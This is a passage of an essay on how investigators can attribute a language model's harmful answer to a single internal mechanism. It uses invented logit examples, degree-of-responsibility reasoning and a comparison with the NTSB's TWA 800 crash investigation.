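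In an invented example, a model is about to write the first token of either a harmful answer or a refusal, and the harmful answer's token leads by 2.0 logits. A mechanism that researchers have identified and named adds 1.4 to the lead. Error nodes, which stand for computation that the researchers' features did not reproduce, add 1.1. Everything else subtracts 0.5.

lead = 1.4 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 2.0

Removing the mechanism still leaves a lead of 0.6, so a model that always picks the higher-scoring token will write the harmful one, even though an investigator might name the mechanism as the cause because its contribution equals 70% of the original lead. (If the model sampled the two tokens according to their probabilities, removing the mechanism would lower the chance of the harmful token from 88% to 65%.) Removing only the error nodes leaves a lead of 0.9. The model refuses only if both are removed,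 so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

This calculation assumes that the contributions add up linearly and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. Under these assumptions, removing a mechanism reverses the output only if it contributed more than 100% of the lead, so a mechanism with a 70% share cannot be a but-for cause.

Contributions against the harmful token shrink its lead, which makes a share of the lead an odd quantity. It is more natural to measure the mechanism's share of the total push towards the harmful token, before subtracting the contributions against it. In the first case that total is 2.5, and the mechanism supplies 56% of it. In case B below, the mechanism is weaker and supplies a smaller share of the push, yet it is a but-for cause.

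| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | +1.4 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Error nodes | +1.1 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Everything else | −0.5 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Lead of the harmful token | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mechanism's share of the push | 56% | 48% | 92% |
| Lead without the mechanism | 0.6 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Lead without the error nodes | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Only case C looks like a failure with one cause. The mechanism's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 in case A to 1 in case B, much as a voter's rises when the result is closer, but the error nodes in case B also have a degree of 1. An investigator who removed only the named mechanism in case B would see the model refuse and might report that the cause had been found, even though removing the undescribed computation would have had the same effect.

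The degree of responsibility also depends on how the investigator divides up the unexplained part. Suppose the error nodes in case A are counted as ten parts that each add 0.11. Removing the named mechanism then reverses the output only after six of those parts are gone, so its degree falls from 1/2 to 1/7, although the model has not changed. Chockler and Halpern assume that everyone knows how the factors combine, just as everyone knows the rules of a vote. Nobody knows how the factors in an unexplained residual combine, so an investigator cannot calculate k reliably.

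### Conditions for a single-cause finding

An investigator can justify naming one cause from a partial explanation, but only if they test what is missing as well as what is known.

The first requirement is that removing the mechanism prevents the failure while the rest of the model is free to respond. If L is the lead, m is the mechanism's contribution and b is how much the rest of the model compensates, the lead after removal is

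L − m + b

and it has to be below zero. In case C it is −1.4 if nothing compensates. McGrath and colleagues found that later parts of their model restored about 70% of the score lost when they removed a middle layer. Compensation on that scale would make b equal to 1.68, and the harmful token would lead again by 0.28. The investigator therefore has to run the model without the mechanism and cannot rely on subtracting numbers in an attribution graph.

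Rival explanations must also fail the same test. In case C, the model still writes the harmful token without the error nodes, so the error nodes fail. In case B they pass, and an accurate finding would have to mention them too. Background conditions, such as the components that process English, will always pass, so the investigator needs a closely matched prompt to set them aside. Walker and Bills give an equivalent example, in which a train driver arrives ten minutes late, the train leaves late, and it later hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but it makes no practical sense to list the lateness as a contributing factor.

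Finally, the investigator has to show that the unexplained residual is small enough, or understood well enough, to rule out any part of it reversing the result. A small total doesn't show this, because large parts can cancel out. The error nodes in case C add only 0.2, but that could be the sum of one part that adds 1.5 and others that subtract 1.3. Removing the part that adds 1.5 would turn the lead of 1.0 into −0.5, and the model would refuse. Replacing the errors with those from a harmless prompt, first all together and then in many different groups, would make such a part less likely but would not rule it out, since nobody can try every way of dividing up the errors.

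Applied to TWA 800, these conditions explain why the NTSB could be firm about the explosion but not about the spark.

| Condition | Tank explosion | Short circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Without it, the failure would not have happened | The break-up began with pressure inside the tank | True if a short circuit supplied the spark |
| Rivals fail | The wreckage excluded a bomb and a structural failure | The NTSB judged other sources unlikely, but never recovered the motor of one fuel pump |
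| The unexplained part cannot reverse the result | Any ignition source would have acted through the explosion | Most of the wiring from inside the tank was missing |

The unidentified ignition source does not undermine the finding about the explosion because it came earlier in the same causal chain. By the same bottleneck argument, an investigator who shows that a harmful answer depended on one internal direction can name that direction without knowing everything that produced it. An unexplained part that operates alongside the named mechanism threatens the finding much more, because it could have produced the failure by itself.

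### Naming one cause or listing several factors

The best reason to name one cause is that people act on it. Walker and Bills favour lists of factors, but they report that organisations often see no need to fix a problem unless an investigation shows that it contributed to an accident. A developer that receives a list of ten factors may fix only the easiest three. If investigators find that one mechanism produced the harmful answer, the developer can test a repair to that mechanism, and outsiders can check whether it worked.

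Naming a cause also helps with accountability. A long list of causes reduces the responsibility assigned to each, just as each voter's degree of responsibility falls to 1/501 in a vote of 1,001–0. A company could exploit this by listing every circumstance it can think of, including some outside its control, so that its own decision becomes one item among twenty.

Accountability can also discourage people from cooperating. NTSB reports are inadmissible as evidence in civil claims for damages, but a RAND study quoted by the ATSB describes the NTSB's probable-cause findings as a "roadmap to liability" for the lawyers on both sides. Walker and Bills argue that parties who expect a lawsuit will read a finding with their liability in mind, and may learn less from it. An AI company that expects a lawsuit might be reluctant to give investigators its training records.

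The strongest argument for listing contributing factors is that the most useful remedy may address one of them rather than the named cause. After TWA 800, better protection for gauge wiring would have helped against short circuits, but making the vapour non-flammable would have helped against every ignition source, including those nobody had thought of. The NTSB concluded that a design philosophy based only on eliminating ignition sources was "fundamentally flawed", because experience had shown that engineers could not predict every source. The broader remedy follows from the contributing factors and does not depend on whether the NTSB was right about the short circuit.

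The NTSB's finding named the event that the evidence established, gave the most likely trigger with a clear warning that it was uncertain, and listed the design decisions that had made the explosion possible. That seems better than a bare list, provided that the investigator states how confident they are in each part. For case A, an investigator could report that the named mechanism and an undescribed part of the computation each pushed the model towards the harmful token, and that the model would still have written it if only one of them had been removed. This is less satisfying than naming one cause, but the developer learns from it that repairing the mechanism would not have prevented the failure.

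### Where the comparison with a crash fails

The NTSB could not fly the same aircraft again with undamaged wiring. It had to rely on wreckage, laboratory tests and other aircraft, so a finding about the "most likely" source was reasonable. A developer that has kept the model and the prompt can rerun the failure thousands of times with one part changed. Investigators with that access should meet a higher standard than the NTSB did, and a finding based only on which features were active would be hard to excuse.

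In other respects the crash was easier to investigate than a model's failure. The NTSB could rule out a bomb because it would have damaged a larger area than any of the missing sections of wreckage. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum size for a mechanism in a language model. Even a very small reconstruction error could contain the direction that controls whether the model refuses.

The crash investigators also had a physical threshold, the energy needed to ignite the vapour. They could reject static electricity because they estimated its energy at 0.03 millijoules, far below that threshold. There is no fixed level of activity at which a feature makes a model comply with a harmful request, because the feature's effect depends on the prompt and on everything else that is active.

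Repairs also differ. Boeing could stop the vapour from becoming flammable without affecting the aircraft's ability to fly, but the components behind a model's harmful answer often have other functions. In *When Thinking Backfires*, switching off the neurons ranked as most important for safety also made the models worse at mathematics.
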